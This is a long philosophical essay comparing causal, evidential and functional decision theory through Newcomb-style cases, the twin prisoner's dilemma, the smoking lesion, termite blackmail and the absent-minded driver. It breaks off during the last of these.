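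A rationalist can reply that CDT also needs a view about who the agent is, because its formula takes the list of options as given. Nothing in the formula stops Twinky from listing four options, one for each combination of her act and the clone's, and then picking the one in which she confesses and the clone keeps quiet. No defender of CDT would allow this, because the clone's act isn't Twinky's to choose. They make that judgement about the agent before they use the formula.

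The reply seems right as far as it goes. Both traditions rely on an assumption about the agent that their formulas leave out. It doesn't follow that the assumptions are equally easy to apply. Twinky has a good working knowledge of which arms she can move and only a hazy idea of which computation her brain performs. (The designer of an AI system is better placed, since she may have drawn the line between program and data herself.)

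If the formulas agree and only the assumption about the agent differs, perhaps the decision theories do not conflict. An anonymous correspondent of Soares, whose emails MIRI published with his answers, came close to this conclusion. The correspondent thought that nobody's decision theory was wrong, but that people had not precisely formulated problems involving very accurate predictors. On this view, FDT shows how to formulate them, and game theorists can then get the right answer with their usual methods.

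Soares disagreed, and gave the prisoner's dilemma as the main case in which FDT is clearly more than a better way of writing problems down. Game theorists insist that rational players confess when they play only once, but two players who know that they both follow FDT stay silent. Soares argued that when game theorists assume that all the players know one another to be rational, they are in effect assuming that all the players use CDT.

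The correspondent could accept all of that and answer that Soares has changed the problem by changing who is choosing. But Schwarz's version does specify the chooser as Twinky, a woman in a cell who wants a short sentence for herself. When a reader suggested that the real question was what one particular prisoner should do, Schwarz agreed and answered that she should confess. He also agreed that people who stay silent fare better, since their twins stay silent too. He treats these as two separate questions, one about an act and one about kinds of people. Soares thinks silence is the right answer to both.

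### Control without identity

One can accept the advice to stay silent without believing that one is an algorithm. If Twinky taps on the wall, the clone taps on hers, and if Twinky tries to be unpredictable, the clone tries too, with the same result. The prisoners therefore cannot choose differently, which rules out two of the four outcomes in the table of sentences. A prisoner who sees this may decide to do whatever she would like both of them to do, and still regard the clone as a separate person.

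The philosopher John Leslie defended a similar view in "Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw" (*Mind*, 1991). As a commenter on Schwarz's report summarises it, if you have a perfect clone and you kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that your clone does the same. Leslie called this relation "quasi-causation" and also applied it to Newcomb's problem. The example doesn't require the thrower to be identical to her clone, or to be anything more abstract than a person.

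A defender of CDT will ask what "ensure" means here. A falling barometer means a storm is almost certainly coming, but pushing the needle up won't prevent it. If the throw is only very strong evidence that the clone throws too, Leslie's "ensure" is just a new name for the evidence that EDT agents already use.

The comparison with a barometer is not quite fair, though. Pushing the needle breaks its connection with the weather, but Twinky can't break her connection with the clone by interfering with herself, because the clone does the same to itself. That is a reason to regard her choice as more than a sign of what the clone will do.

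However, the clone controls Twinky exactly as much as Twinky controls the clone. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* suggests that this symmetry separates the two theories. At most one of "A causes B" and "B causes A" can be true, while "if I did this, my copy would" and "if my copy did this, I would" can both be true. To a defender of CDT, the symmetry suggests that neither prisoner controls the other and that their shared origin explains both choices. Leslie's supporters and CDT's disagree here about what control is, even if they agree that Twinky is a person and that her clone is someone else.

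EDT also recommends silence. Given that Twinky stays silent, the clone is certain to do the same, so an EDT agent expects one year for silence and five for confessing. An FDT agent gets the same figures, but EDT derives them from ordinary conditional probability, without a node for an abstract computation. So the very strong intuition many people have that one should stay silent with a copy next door is poor evidence that one is an algorithm.

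How much people rest on that intuition matters because some rationalists draw much stronger conclusions from the algorithmic picture. They think that if you are an algorithm, you should give weight to instances of you that don't physically exist, such as those in a situation that could have arisen but did not. The case of a physical clone in the next cell doesn't support that conclusion. It would need an argument that you are the algorithm and not just this particular person, and someone could always stay silent in Twinky's position without accepting such an argument.

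At least one recent defence of the rationalist view accepts that the view needs such an argument. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a sequence of LessWrong posts from 2026, holds that the full view doesn't make sense without metaphysical commitments, and defends them as true. The sequence starts from the argument, in the post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, that the view's advice amounts to loyalty to one's past self. But a footnote in that post sets aside the question of what other agents like oneself would do, as part of the older dispute between EDT and CDT. Twinky could therefore be loyal to her past self and still not know what to assume about the clone.

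### Two calculators

Exact duplicates are the easy case, but rationalists also want their advice to cover predictors and people who merely reason alike. They therefore need to say when two different physical systems carry out the same computation. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no fact of the matter about when they do.

MacAskill asks the reader to imagine an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours wouldn't, and leaves it out whenever ours would show one. For two plus two, it shows −4. If the minus sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then outputs its negative. If people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill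 thinks there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone chooses to read the displays.

If he is right, FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem depends on a choice of notation. Under FDT, the agent should take one box if we interpret the symbols in the predictor's model so that the model runs her algorithm, and both boxes if we interpret them so that it doesn't.

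In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a consistent translation matches each output of one with an output of the other. Suppose the predictor's simulation answers in French. The agent can compare the pair "one box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two boxes" and "deux boîtes", and one pair goes with a better result than the other whether or not anyone calls the algorithms the same. She and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but she can ignore these differences because they don't affect what is in the box.

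A defender of FDT can also stop asking for sameness. Under either reading of the minus sign, what the foreign calculator shows depends on the sum of two and two. If that sum were five, one machine would show 5 and the other −5. The agent needs to know whether a different output from her would go with a different output from the predictor, and two quite different algorithms can be connected in this way. (Supposing that two and two make five is a counterpossible, with all the trouble that brings.)

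MacAskill expected a move like this and thinks that any account of how one algorithm's output depends on another's will face the same indeterminacy. He also worries that there are too many translations. Some process in the American economy might be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. Then, if the algorithm had returned something else, the economy would have been different too, and that difference would far outweigh whatever was at stake in the boxes.

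Philosophers of mind have worried about this for decades. Shagrir recounts that Hilary Putnam, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), set out a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a simple abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Roughly, one can label the successive physical states of a rock, after the fact, as the successive states of the machine. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that, on this view, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

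David Chalmers proposed a stricter condition in "A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition", whose abstract appears in the LessWrong post *Chalmers on Computation*. On his account, a system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. This requires that the system would have moved to the right next state even if its state or input had been different. Searle's wall would not have responded properly if someone had typed a different letter. The American economy would almost certainly fail this test too, so Chalmers's condition rules out most of the accidental matches that worry MacAskill.

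Shagrir argues that on Chalmers's theory a single system can implement several automata at once, so a system can have more than one algorithm. For example, a device might have two inputs, each of which can have a low, medium or high voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only high voltage as a 1, the device computes "and", since it returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we count medium voltage as a 1 too, it computes "or". Both descriptions fit what the device would do with every possible input.

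In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla (2016) offers a rival to the approach that Putnam and Chalmers share. He holds that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it, so the system must move reliably between states as the model's instructions specify. This relation is less mysterious than "mirroring", but it doesn't obviously settle MacAskill's question, because more than one model might accurately describe the same system.

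Abram Demski, in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, accepts some indeterminacy. Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as degrees of belief rather than objective facts about the world, and judgements about what depends on what could be subjective in the same way. He thinks we need facts about which computations are happening for other purposes too, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. But he admits that less indeterminacy is better, and that an account on which nearly everything runs nearly every algorithm would be useless.

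None of this weakens the advice in Twinky's case much, because any accurate description of her also fits her clone. Whichever algorithm we say she runs, the clone runs it too. Someone could arbitrarily interpret Twinky's behaviour in one notation and the clone's in another, but the two would still both confess or both refuse.

That supports the advice to stay silent more than it supports the identification thesis. Where the case for silence is most convincing, the prisoners' physical likeness is enough to show that they will act alike, without any appeal to an algorithm. The algorithm is needed only when the two systems are built differently, as a person and a predictor's model are, and MacAskill's doubts have some force in those cases.

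### Whose sentence counts

In the emails that MIRI published, Soares's correspondent granted that FDT gives the best plan in advance, but also suggested that someone who cares about her own life from now on, and not about the lives of other instances, should do whatever is best for her given what she knows, as CDT advises.

This runs together what an agent controls and what she wants. "I am the algorithm", "I control the algorithm" and "I care about its other instances" are separate claims, and Twinky could accept any one of them without the others. Her calculation depends on what she thinks she controls and on whose years in prison she counts:

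| What she takes herself to control | Whose years she counts | Expected years if she confesses | Expected years if she stays silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own act | Her own | 5 − 5*q* | 10 − 9*q* | Confess |
| Her own act | Both prisoners' equally | 10 | 10 − 8*q* | Stay silent |
| The shared output | Her own | 5 | 1 | Stay silent |
| The shared output | Both prisoners' equally | 10 | 2 | Stay silent |

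The table has no column for whether Twinky *is* the algorithm, because the answer affects the calculation only if it changes what she thinks she controls or what she cares about. A completely selfish Twinky who thinks she controls the shared output stays silent for her own sake. The correspondent's selfish person would confess only if she also thought she didn't control what the clone does.

The row in which Twinky controls only her own act but cares about both prisoners comes from Schwarz. He points out that silence is the dominant option for a CDT agent who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. They serve two years in total if both stay silent and ten otherwise, so her silence never lengthens the total, and it shortens it if the clone is also silent. If Twinky instead gives each of the clone's years half the weight of her own, silence is no longer dominant, and under CDT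 she should stay silent only if she thinks the clone is more than about 42 per cent likely to do the same.

Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent who cares about others than a selfish agent who follows FDT. This is a sensible proposal about what to build, but it changes the prisoner's desires. In his own version of the case, neither prisoner cares about the other, and CDT and FDT recommend different acts.

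Wei Dai noticed that UDT, his own theory, has trouble with a common kind of selfishness. He explains in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that UDT ranks possible histories of the world. A history can record that the prisoner in one cell served a year and the prisoner in the other served ten, but nothing in it marks either of them as "me". An agent who wants this person, whoever she is, to do well therefore cannot express that desire as a ranking of histories. Dai concludes that UDT in effect forces an agent to be altruistic towards her copies.

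In the twin's dilemma this does no harm, because the total sentence and the selfish sentence favour the same choice. (Another commenter claims that FDT is incoherent for identical copies who don't value each other's welfare. Twinky's case suggests otherwise, since each prisoner can rank the two outputs by her own sentence and get the same ranking.)

Problems arise when the copies' interests conflict. Suppose a guard tells each prisoner her cell number, then makes an offer to the one in cell 1. If she accepts, she serves three years and the other goes free. If she refuses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Before hearing her number, even a selfish prisoner would favour a policy of accepting, which gives her an average of one and a half years, against five for refusing. Once she learns she is in cell 1, she has a selfish reason to refuse. If UDT counts both prisoners' years equally, it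 recommends accepting, because the total is three years rather than ten.

She might keep UDT but count only the years served by the prisoner in cell 1. A commenter suggested something similar, and Dai answered that she would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way. She would care about whoever fits a certain description instead of about herself. Dai saw this as a real problem for a theory of human choice, since people plausibly are selfish in the ordinary way. He thought it mattered much less for AI systems, because it doesn't seem to make sense to give them selfish values.

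Schwarz's Procreation case has the same structure, with a father in place of the clone. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that parenthood would make him miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that the man would never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have a child.

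Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, life as a parent 40, and never having existed 0. Suppose also that his father was certain to have him if FDT recommended having children, and had a 30 per cent chance of having him otherwise. An FDT agent who ignores that he already exists compares 40 for having a child with 0.3 × 100 = 30 for not having one, so he has a child. A CDT agent compares 40 with 100 and stays childless.

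If the agent is an algorithm, the father and the son are one agent, which is hard to believe. The claim also doesn't support FDT's advice, because an algorithm that cared about everyone who ran it would count the father's happiness too. If the output is to have a child, the two lives are worth 80 in total, leaving earlier generations aside. If the output is not to have one, the father's life is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82 on average and the son's is worth 30, for a total of 112. Counting both men therefore reverses the recommendation. FDT recommends having a child only because the son cares about himself alone while supposing that the output settles what both men do.

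A commenter on Schwarz's report objected that if each generation's choice were certain to match the last, the story would need an endless line of ancestors who had children only because their own fathers did. Schwarz replied that he meant an imperfect connection, and that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The commenter thought they do better because they are more likely to exist, but that advantage disappears if we compare only people who are alive to make the choice.

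Schwarz also wonders why FDT agents suppose something about FDT in general. The man could suppose instead that he is the kind of agent who has no children, which is an ordinary possibility and implies nothing about everyone else who uses the theory. His father's choice might well then stay the same. Twinky's case is less clear. If she supposes that she is the kind of person who stays silent, then either her clone is that kind of person too, because they have the same origin, or Twinky has become different from her clone. The supposition doesn't settle which, so the original question of what to hold fixed is still open.

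### Before and after the cloning

The timing of the cloning helps show whether the two sides really disagree. In his answers to the correspondent, which MIRI published, Soares argues that CDT agents should commit now to behaving like FDT agents in all problems that begin in the future. They will make no such commitment about problems that have already begun. So if Twinky can bind herself to silence the day before the authorities clone her, a defender of CDT will tell her to do it, because the clone will inherit the resolution. If she gets the chance an hour after the cloning, the same person will tell her not to bother, since nothing she does now affects the clone, while rationalists recommend silence in both cases.

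Suppose the two sides avoid the words "I", "agent" and "rational". They agree that two women in two cells carry out the same computation and will act alike, and that the woman in this cell wants only a short sentence for herself. One side still tells her to sign the confession, and the other tells her not to. A rationalist could remove the conflict by saying that the advice is for the algorithm and not for the woman, but this would not fit Soares's belief that ordinary people can follow FDT's prescriptions, which he applies to his own choices. A rationalist could also give up the claim that anyone is an algorithm and still tell Twinky not to sign, by claiming only that she settles what her clone does.

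## The smoking lesion and termite blackmail: which correlations count

FDT agrees with EDT rather than CDT in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, but it agrees with CDT rather than EDT in the smoking lesion and a newer puzzle about termites. FDT is therefore not just a more complicated version of EDT. In the smoking lesion and the termite puzzle, the agent's act would be a sign of something she dreads, but neither the act nor the computation behind it brings that thing about.

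### A harmless cigarette

The philosopher Brian Skyrms described the smoking lesion in 1980. In his imaginary world, a lesion in the arteries kills people and also makes them love to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99 per cent of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1 per cent of people without it. An agent has to decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

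Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. An EDT agent who treats her act as news then calculates

$$EU_{\mathrm{EDT}}(\text{smoke})=0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000=11{,}000$$

$$EU_{\mathrm{EDT}}(\text{refrain})=0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$$

These are the figures from Newcomb's problem, with cancer in place of the empty box, and she refrains from smoking. She would still refrain if the link between smoking and the lesion were far weaker, as long as the lesion were at least a little over a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among abstainers.

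A CDT agent reasons that smoking can't cause the lesion. If *c* is her probability of dying of cancer, smoking is worth 1,000,000(1 − *c*) + 1,000 and refraining is worth 1,000,000(1 − *c*), so she smokes.

An FDT agent smokes too, though her calculation is stranger. The lesion works by changing what people like, so Yudkowsky and Soares give her two possible decision functions, one for a person who enjoys smoking and one for a person who slightly dislikes it. She can't tell which of them she is running. Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion, and *q* her probability that the function of the person who dislikes smoking returns "smoke". When she sets the output of the other function, *p* stays where it was:

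$$\text{smoke: } p\,(10{,}000+1{,}000)+(1-p)(990{,}000+1{,}000\,q)$$

$$\text{refrain: } p\,(10{,}000)+(1-p)(990{,}000+1{,}000\,q)$$

Smoking is better by 1,000*p*. (The gain isn't the full $1,000 because the function she is setting controls her act only if she has the lesion.)

Gibbard and Harper argued that nobody can consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke, but an FDT agent does both. Yudkowsky defended the combination by pointing out that a CDT agent would bind herself in advance to one-boxing but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, because doing so would not improve her health, however early she did it. So the two problems differ even by CDT's own standards.

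### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT can reasonably reply that an EDT agent who knows her own desires would smoke as well. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this "tickle defence" in the 1980s. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, the agent can notice that desire (the tickle) before she decides. The desire is evidence that she has the lesion, but once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence.

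Suppose that 90 per cent of people who feel the urge have the lesion, and that the lesion has no bearing on which of them smoke. An agent who feels the urge then has an 89.2 per cent chance of cancer whether or not she smokes. Under EDT, smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so EDT now recommends smoking by the same margin as CDT.

To block this defence, the lesion would have to influence the agent's choice in a way she can't detect even by reflecting on her own desires. Schwarz thinks two defenders of EDT, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, have argued convincingly that medical cases of this kind would have to be highly unusual.

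Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. They add that it also treats EDT unfairly by giving the agent false statistics. If she lives among other EDT agents, none of them smoke, so there is no correlation between smoking and the lesion. Her statistics would be accurate only if she unknowingly lived among people who decide differently from her.

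The smoking lesion is therefore weak evidence against EDT. But the tickle defence also weakens EDT's case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent who knows her own leanings well enough may learn nothing new about the forecast from her act, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that EDT with Eells's defence recommends taking both boxes. A defender of EDT who wants to smoke and also take one box must claim that the predictor detects something about her choice that she can't know before she makes it.

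### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) devised a problem that self-knowledge doesn't solve, and Levinstein and Soares later used it against EDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, who is always right and always honest, finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to her. He sends a letter if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. The letter explains this rule, and she receives it. (The usual name for the case is XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two.)

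An EDT agent pays. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she has them, so she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. The tickle defence can't help her, because even if she knows all her desires, and even that she is about to pay, the letter and the payment together still guarantee that she has no termites.

A CDT agent refuses. The termites either were in the walls before the letter arrived or were not, so paying simply costs her $1,000.

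An FDT agent also refuses, but she compares the two outputs as if the letter had not yet arrived. Her decision function's output affects whether she gets a letter, but not whether she has termites. Suppose the rumour has a 1 per cent chance of being true. If the function returns "pay", she loses $1,000,000 in the 1 per cent of cases with termites and $1,000 in all the others, an average of $10,990. If it returns "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 in the cases with termites and nothing in the others, an average of $10,000.

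Suppose 1,000 homeowners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and ten houses in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 990 payers whose houses have no termites and collects $990,000. He also writes to the ten refusers whose houses have termites. The other 990 refusers get no letter and keep their money. A defender of EDT can correctly point out that, among people who got a letter, the payers lost $1,000 each and the refusers $1,000,000 each. This resembles the one-boxers' question about why two-boxers aren't rich, but the comparison leaves out the 990 refusers who got no letter.

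CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose an agent receives the letter, has termites and refuses. If she follows CDT, she thinks that paying would have left her with the letter, the termites and $1,000 less, which means that an infallible predictor would have been wrong. If she follows FDT, she thinks that the letter would never have come.

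The verdicts so far are:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Confess | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain, or smoke with the tickle defence | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

In each of these problems, at least one of the two academic theories agrees with the rationalist one. Updating also matters in the termite problem. An updateless EDT agent would refuse to pay, because learning at the start of time that she is a payer would give her no evidence about termites. EDT's trouble here therefore comes from both treating the act as evidence and judging it after reading the letter.

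### Supposing the impossible

FDT needs a principle for which correlations an agent should preserve when she imagines choosing differently. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to let the predictor's forecast vary with her output while holding the lesion and the termites fixed. In general, she has to judge what else would change if her decision function's output were different from what it actually is.

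Ideally they would have an operator that takes any sentence of logic or mathematics and revises the agent's probabilities to fit a scenario in which the sentence is true. It might give, for example, the probability that one famous conjecture would hold if another were false. They say it isn't clear how to define such an operator. Their formula instead assumes that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on her output. They say perhaps the largest open problem for FDT is how she could work out that graph from observation.

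They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for it to be false. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because the mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is false, while an FDT agent who is almost sure that her function returns "one box" still has to describe a world in which it returns "two boxes". That description must stay useful however sure she becomes.

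Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected the alternative of having her suppose that she uses a different decision function, which is possible. The predictor modelled the function she actually has, so she would also need to suppose that he forecast its output as if it behaved like the replacement, and she would again be supposing something impossible.

Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing impossible things. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions work that way, anything follows from them. Supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would then imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

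Perhaps the agent can refuse to draw all those conclusions, but Schwarz argues that the agent's revised probabilities are then incoherent. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something it rules out, which the classical rules of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler constraints on preference, extends to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

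He also asks what else the agent should hold fixed. Suppose FDT returns one act in Newcomb's problem and another in a blackmail problem. When the agent imagines a different output in Newcomb's problem, does the output in the blackmail problem stay the same? If it may change too, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski answered the worry about incoherence that MacAskill had mentioned. He relies on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Logical induction doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows, so it relaxes the classical rule that FDT seems to break. But Demski concedes that it hasn't yet supplied the suppositions FDT needs. So far it has produced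 only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT.

Demski also points to simplified models in which the suppositions are precise. In one, modal UDT, the agent is a program that reasons about what it can prove. The program will take only one act, but the logic of provability gives it a well-defined set of possible worlds in which to consider the others. Another model uses the decision trees of ordinary game theory and needs no impossible suppositions. These results are real but cover a narrow range of agents. Demski admits that some formal versions of FDT still take both boxes in problems where he wants them to take one.

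Demski thinks the lack of a general account would be damning if some other theory could avoid the problem, but he doubts that any can. He argued that CDT has the problem too, because physics is mathematics, so supposing a different physical event ultimately means supposing different mathematics. Another commenter objected that one can describe a physical system mathematically and then ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed, without supposing any false mathematics. Demski agreed that he needed to say more and withdrew the argument.

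Schwarz rejects a related charge, that CDT agents imagine the body doing one thing while the decision function returns another. He says a CDT agent who considers taking one box can imagine a possible scenario in which her decision function returns "one box". EDT has more of a problem, because a program that can prove which act it will take has nothing to condition on when it considers the alternatives. For ordinary human agents, though, FDT as published needs impossible suppositions, while both academic theories can do without them.

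### Predictors who go by nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill asks which correlations between prediction and choice matter to FDT. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. The predictor isn't running or modelling anyone's algorithm, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors would be like this. They might go by the agent's past choices, or paint the transparent box her favourite colour because they know she will struggle to leave it. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

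Stuart Armstrong replied that two-boxing is obviously right here, because the agent can't change her nationality by leaving $1,000 behind. Another commenter pointed out that EDT may also recommend two-boxing. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for no English person, an Englishman who knows his nationality has no chance of a million whatever he does. The tickle defence applies again, because an agent who knows whether she has the trait the predictor uses learns nothing more about the box from her act. EDT, CDT and FDT therefore all recommend taking both boxes.

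In the remaining cases, the agent doesn't know whether she has the trait, perhaps because it is a gene, and EDT recommends one box while FDT recommends two. MacAskill can fairly say that many people who favour one-boxing never asked how the predictor worked. Demski is also somewhat uneasy, and suggests that the line between correlations that count and those that don't may be blurrier than it looks. If some Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they heard as children, and the agent heard it too, then perhaps they would have chosen differently if she had. But if only a tenth of Scots are in that group, the effect might be too small to change her decision.

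MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendations jump arbitrarily. In his example, a physical condition, like the lesion, makes people inclined to one-box and also directly causes money to appear in the box. FDT treats this as mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. He then adds a person who inspects the condition and decides whether to put in the money based on it. MacAskill presumes that FDT would now recommend one-boxing, because someone is making a prediction. He then imagines gradually making this person less sophisticated, or making the physical process more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

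One commenter, who worked at MIRI, denied that adding the person changes anything. The condition still comes before the decision and doesn't depend on it, so FDT should recommend taking two boxes in both cases. This seems right, and it removes MacAskill's most striking example, though not his gradual series.

Armstrong and Demski made a more general reply, that any theory which picks the best option will sometimes switch suddenly. Suppose the agent gives probability *m* to the forecast depending on her decision function, as in the 99 per cent version of Newcomb's problem, and otherwise treats the contents of the box as fixed. One-boxing gains $979,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second, so it is better when

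$$979{,}000\,m>1{,}000\,(1-m)$$

which holds once *m* passes about 0.1 per cent. The values change smoothly, and only the choice jumps.

This answers MacAskill if the agent is unsure whether the dependence exists, or if dependence comes in degrees, but not if the agent knows every physical fact and the dependence is all or nothing. In that case, a trivial physical change would make the value of one-boxing itself jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a less accurate model of the agent weakens the dependence without eliminating it, which suggests that dependence comes in degrees, but they give no way to measure them.

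### FDT without impossible suppositions

To avoid the trouble with supposing the impossible, the agent could ask what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm returns a given act, which is an ordinary question about evidence. Bentham's Bulldog argued in June 2026 that this change turns FDT into updateless EDT. Learning that her algorithm takes one box would raise her confidence that she has a gene for one-boxing, so she should take one box even when the predictor checks only the gene. Learning that her algorithm smokes would be evidence of the lesion, so she shouldn't smoke. FDT's defenders reject both conclusions.

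They might count only what she would learn from her decision about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a case in which an algorithm checks her for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision is now evidence about an algorithm's output, so the revised theory recommends not smoking, even though she has no more influence over her health than before.

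The argument depends on how the lesion works. If the lesion only produces an urge to smoke, a rationalist can treat the urge as something the agent observes. She would then learn nothing about whether she will feel the urge from knowing that her algorithm smokes whenever it observes one. Bentham's Bulldog's objection therefore requires a lesion that affects the agent's reasoning. Such lesions are conceivable, so the objection stands, but it covers fewer cases than it first appears to.

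The reworked FDT that has at least one published decision theorist as an adherent, "pragmatic FDT", appeared days later. It defines a procedure in place of a theory of impossible worlds. The agent begins by working out what CDT recommends. She then looks for parts of the world whose behaviour probably matches her own decision process, up to a relabelling of inputs and outputs. For each apparent match, she considers the rules she could follow for turning inputs into outputs. If *r* is her probability that the match is genuine, she values a rule *f* at

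$$V(f)=r\,V_{\text{match}}(f)+(1-r)\,V_{\text{causal}}(f)$$

Here *V*<sub>match</sub> is the expected utility if the other process follows the corresponding rule, and *V*<sub>causal</sub> is the expected utility if the world behaves as CDT assumes. She adopts the best rule if it beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follows CDT.

She looks for matches with ordinary tools. She can compare code, feed two systems many inputs to try to make them diverge, or run randomised trials on a predictor to see whether he tracks decisions or only a trait correlated with them. A faithful simulation of her counts as a match, so she takes one box. Nothing suggests that a gene would vary with her decision, so she doesn't count it as a match, and she takes both boxes in the gene version and smokes in the lesion case.

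This clearly improves on a theory that takes the graph as given. It also answers the worry that FDT must always reduce to EDT, since a strong correlation isn't enough to count as a match. Some of the old difficulty remains, because "probably matches" leaves a good deal to the agent's judgement, and an agent who is better at finding matches may get different advice about the same predictor than one who is worse at it. But anyone who uses a scientific theory to work out which of two correlated things depends on the other has to exercise this kind of judgement.

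### Classifying a dispute with an undefined theory

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher quoted in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, attributes much of the academics' lack of interest in the LessWrong theories to a "semantic disagreement" about what decision theory is for. FDT's missing central definition might seem to support him, since it is hard to contradict a theory whose recommendations aren't settled.

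Yet the missing definition matters more in some problems than in others. Any account of FDT that its defenders would accept has to keep the presence of termites fixed when the homeowner's output changes, so the advice to refuse holds even without a definition. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT, similarly argues that FDT's answers are right and leaves the theory of logical counterfactuals to others.

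In the smoking lesion, specifying what the agent believes removes most of the disagreement. If she has noticed her urge and knows that her choice carries no further information about the lesion, all three theories recommend smoking. If she hasn't noticed it, EDT recommends refraining because of what she doesn't know about herself. Many arguments about the case have been about which of these agents it describes.

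No such clarification removes the disagreement over the termite letter. The homeowner knows the predictor's rule, knows her own beliefs and desires, and wants only to lose as little money as possible. An EDT agent sends the $1,000, and a CDT or FDT agent keeps it. All three are deciding what to do after receiving the letter. The dispute is between two academic theories, EDT and CDT, and the rationalists side with CDT.

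FDT's defenders haven't settled how to treat predictors that fall between a perfect simulation and a gene, such as an old friend with a good instinct for what the agent will do. Until they can say whether the friend's hunch depends on the agent's decision function, FDT makes no definite recommendation in a version of Newcomb's problem where the friend is the predictor, so two-boxers have none to dispute.

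## The absent-minded driver: one plan or several choosers

The absent-minded driver problem raises the question of who is choosing, but it involves no predictor, clone or lesion, only one man with a faulty memory on one night. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the problem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), and several game theorists replied in the same issue of the journal.

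### A plan made in a bar

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He knows that the highway has two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. He also knows that the exits look alike and that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

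He therefore can't plan to leave at the second exit only. If his only options are always leaving and always continuing, he should plan to continue and get 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him past both. Leaving is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to leave. Yet if he leaves at exits, he would never reach the second, so this must be the first, and he should drive on. Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical because he always knew he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed since the bar.

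Randomising improves the plan but doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, so the best plan is to roll a die at each exit and leave on a one or a two. This plan has an expected value of 4/3.

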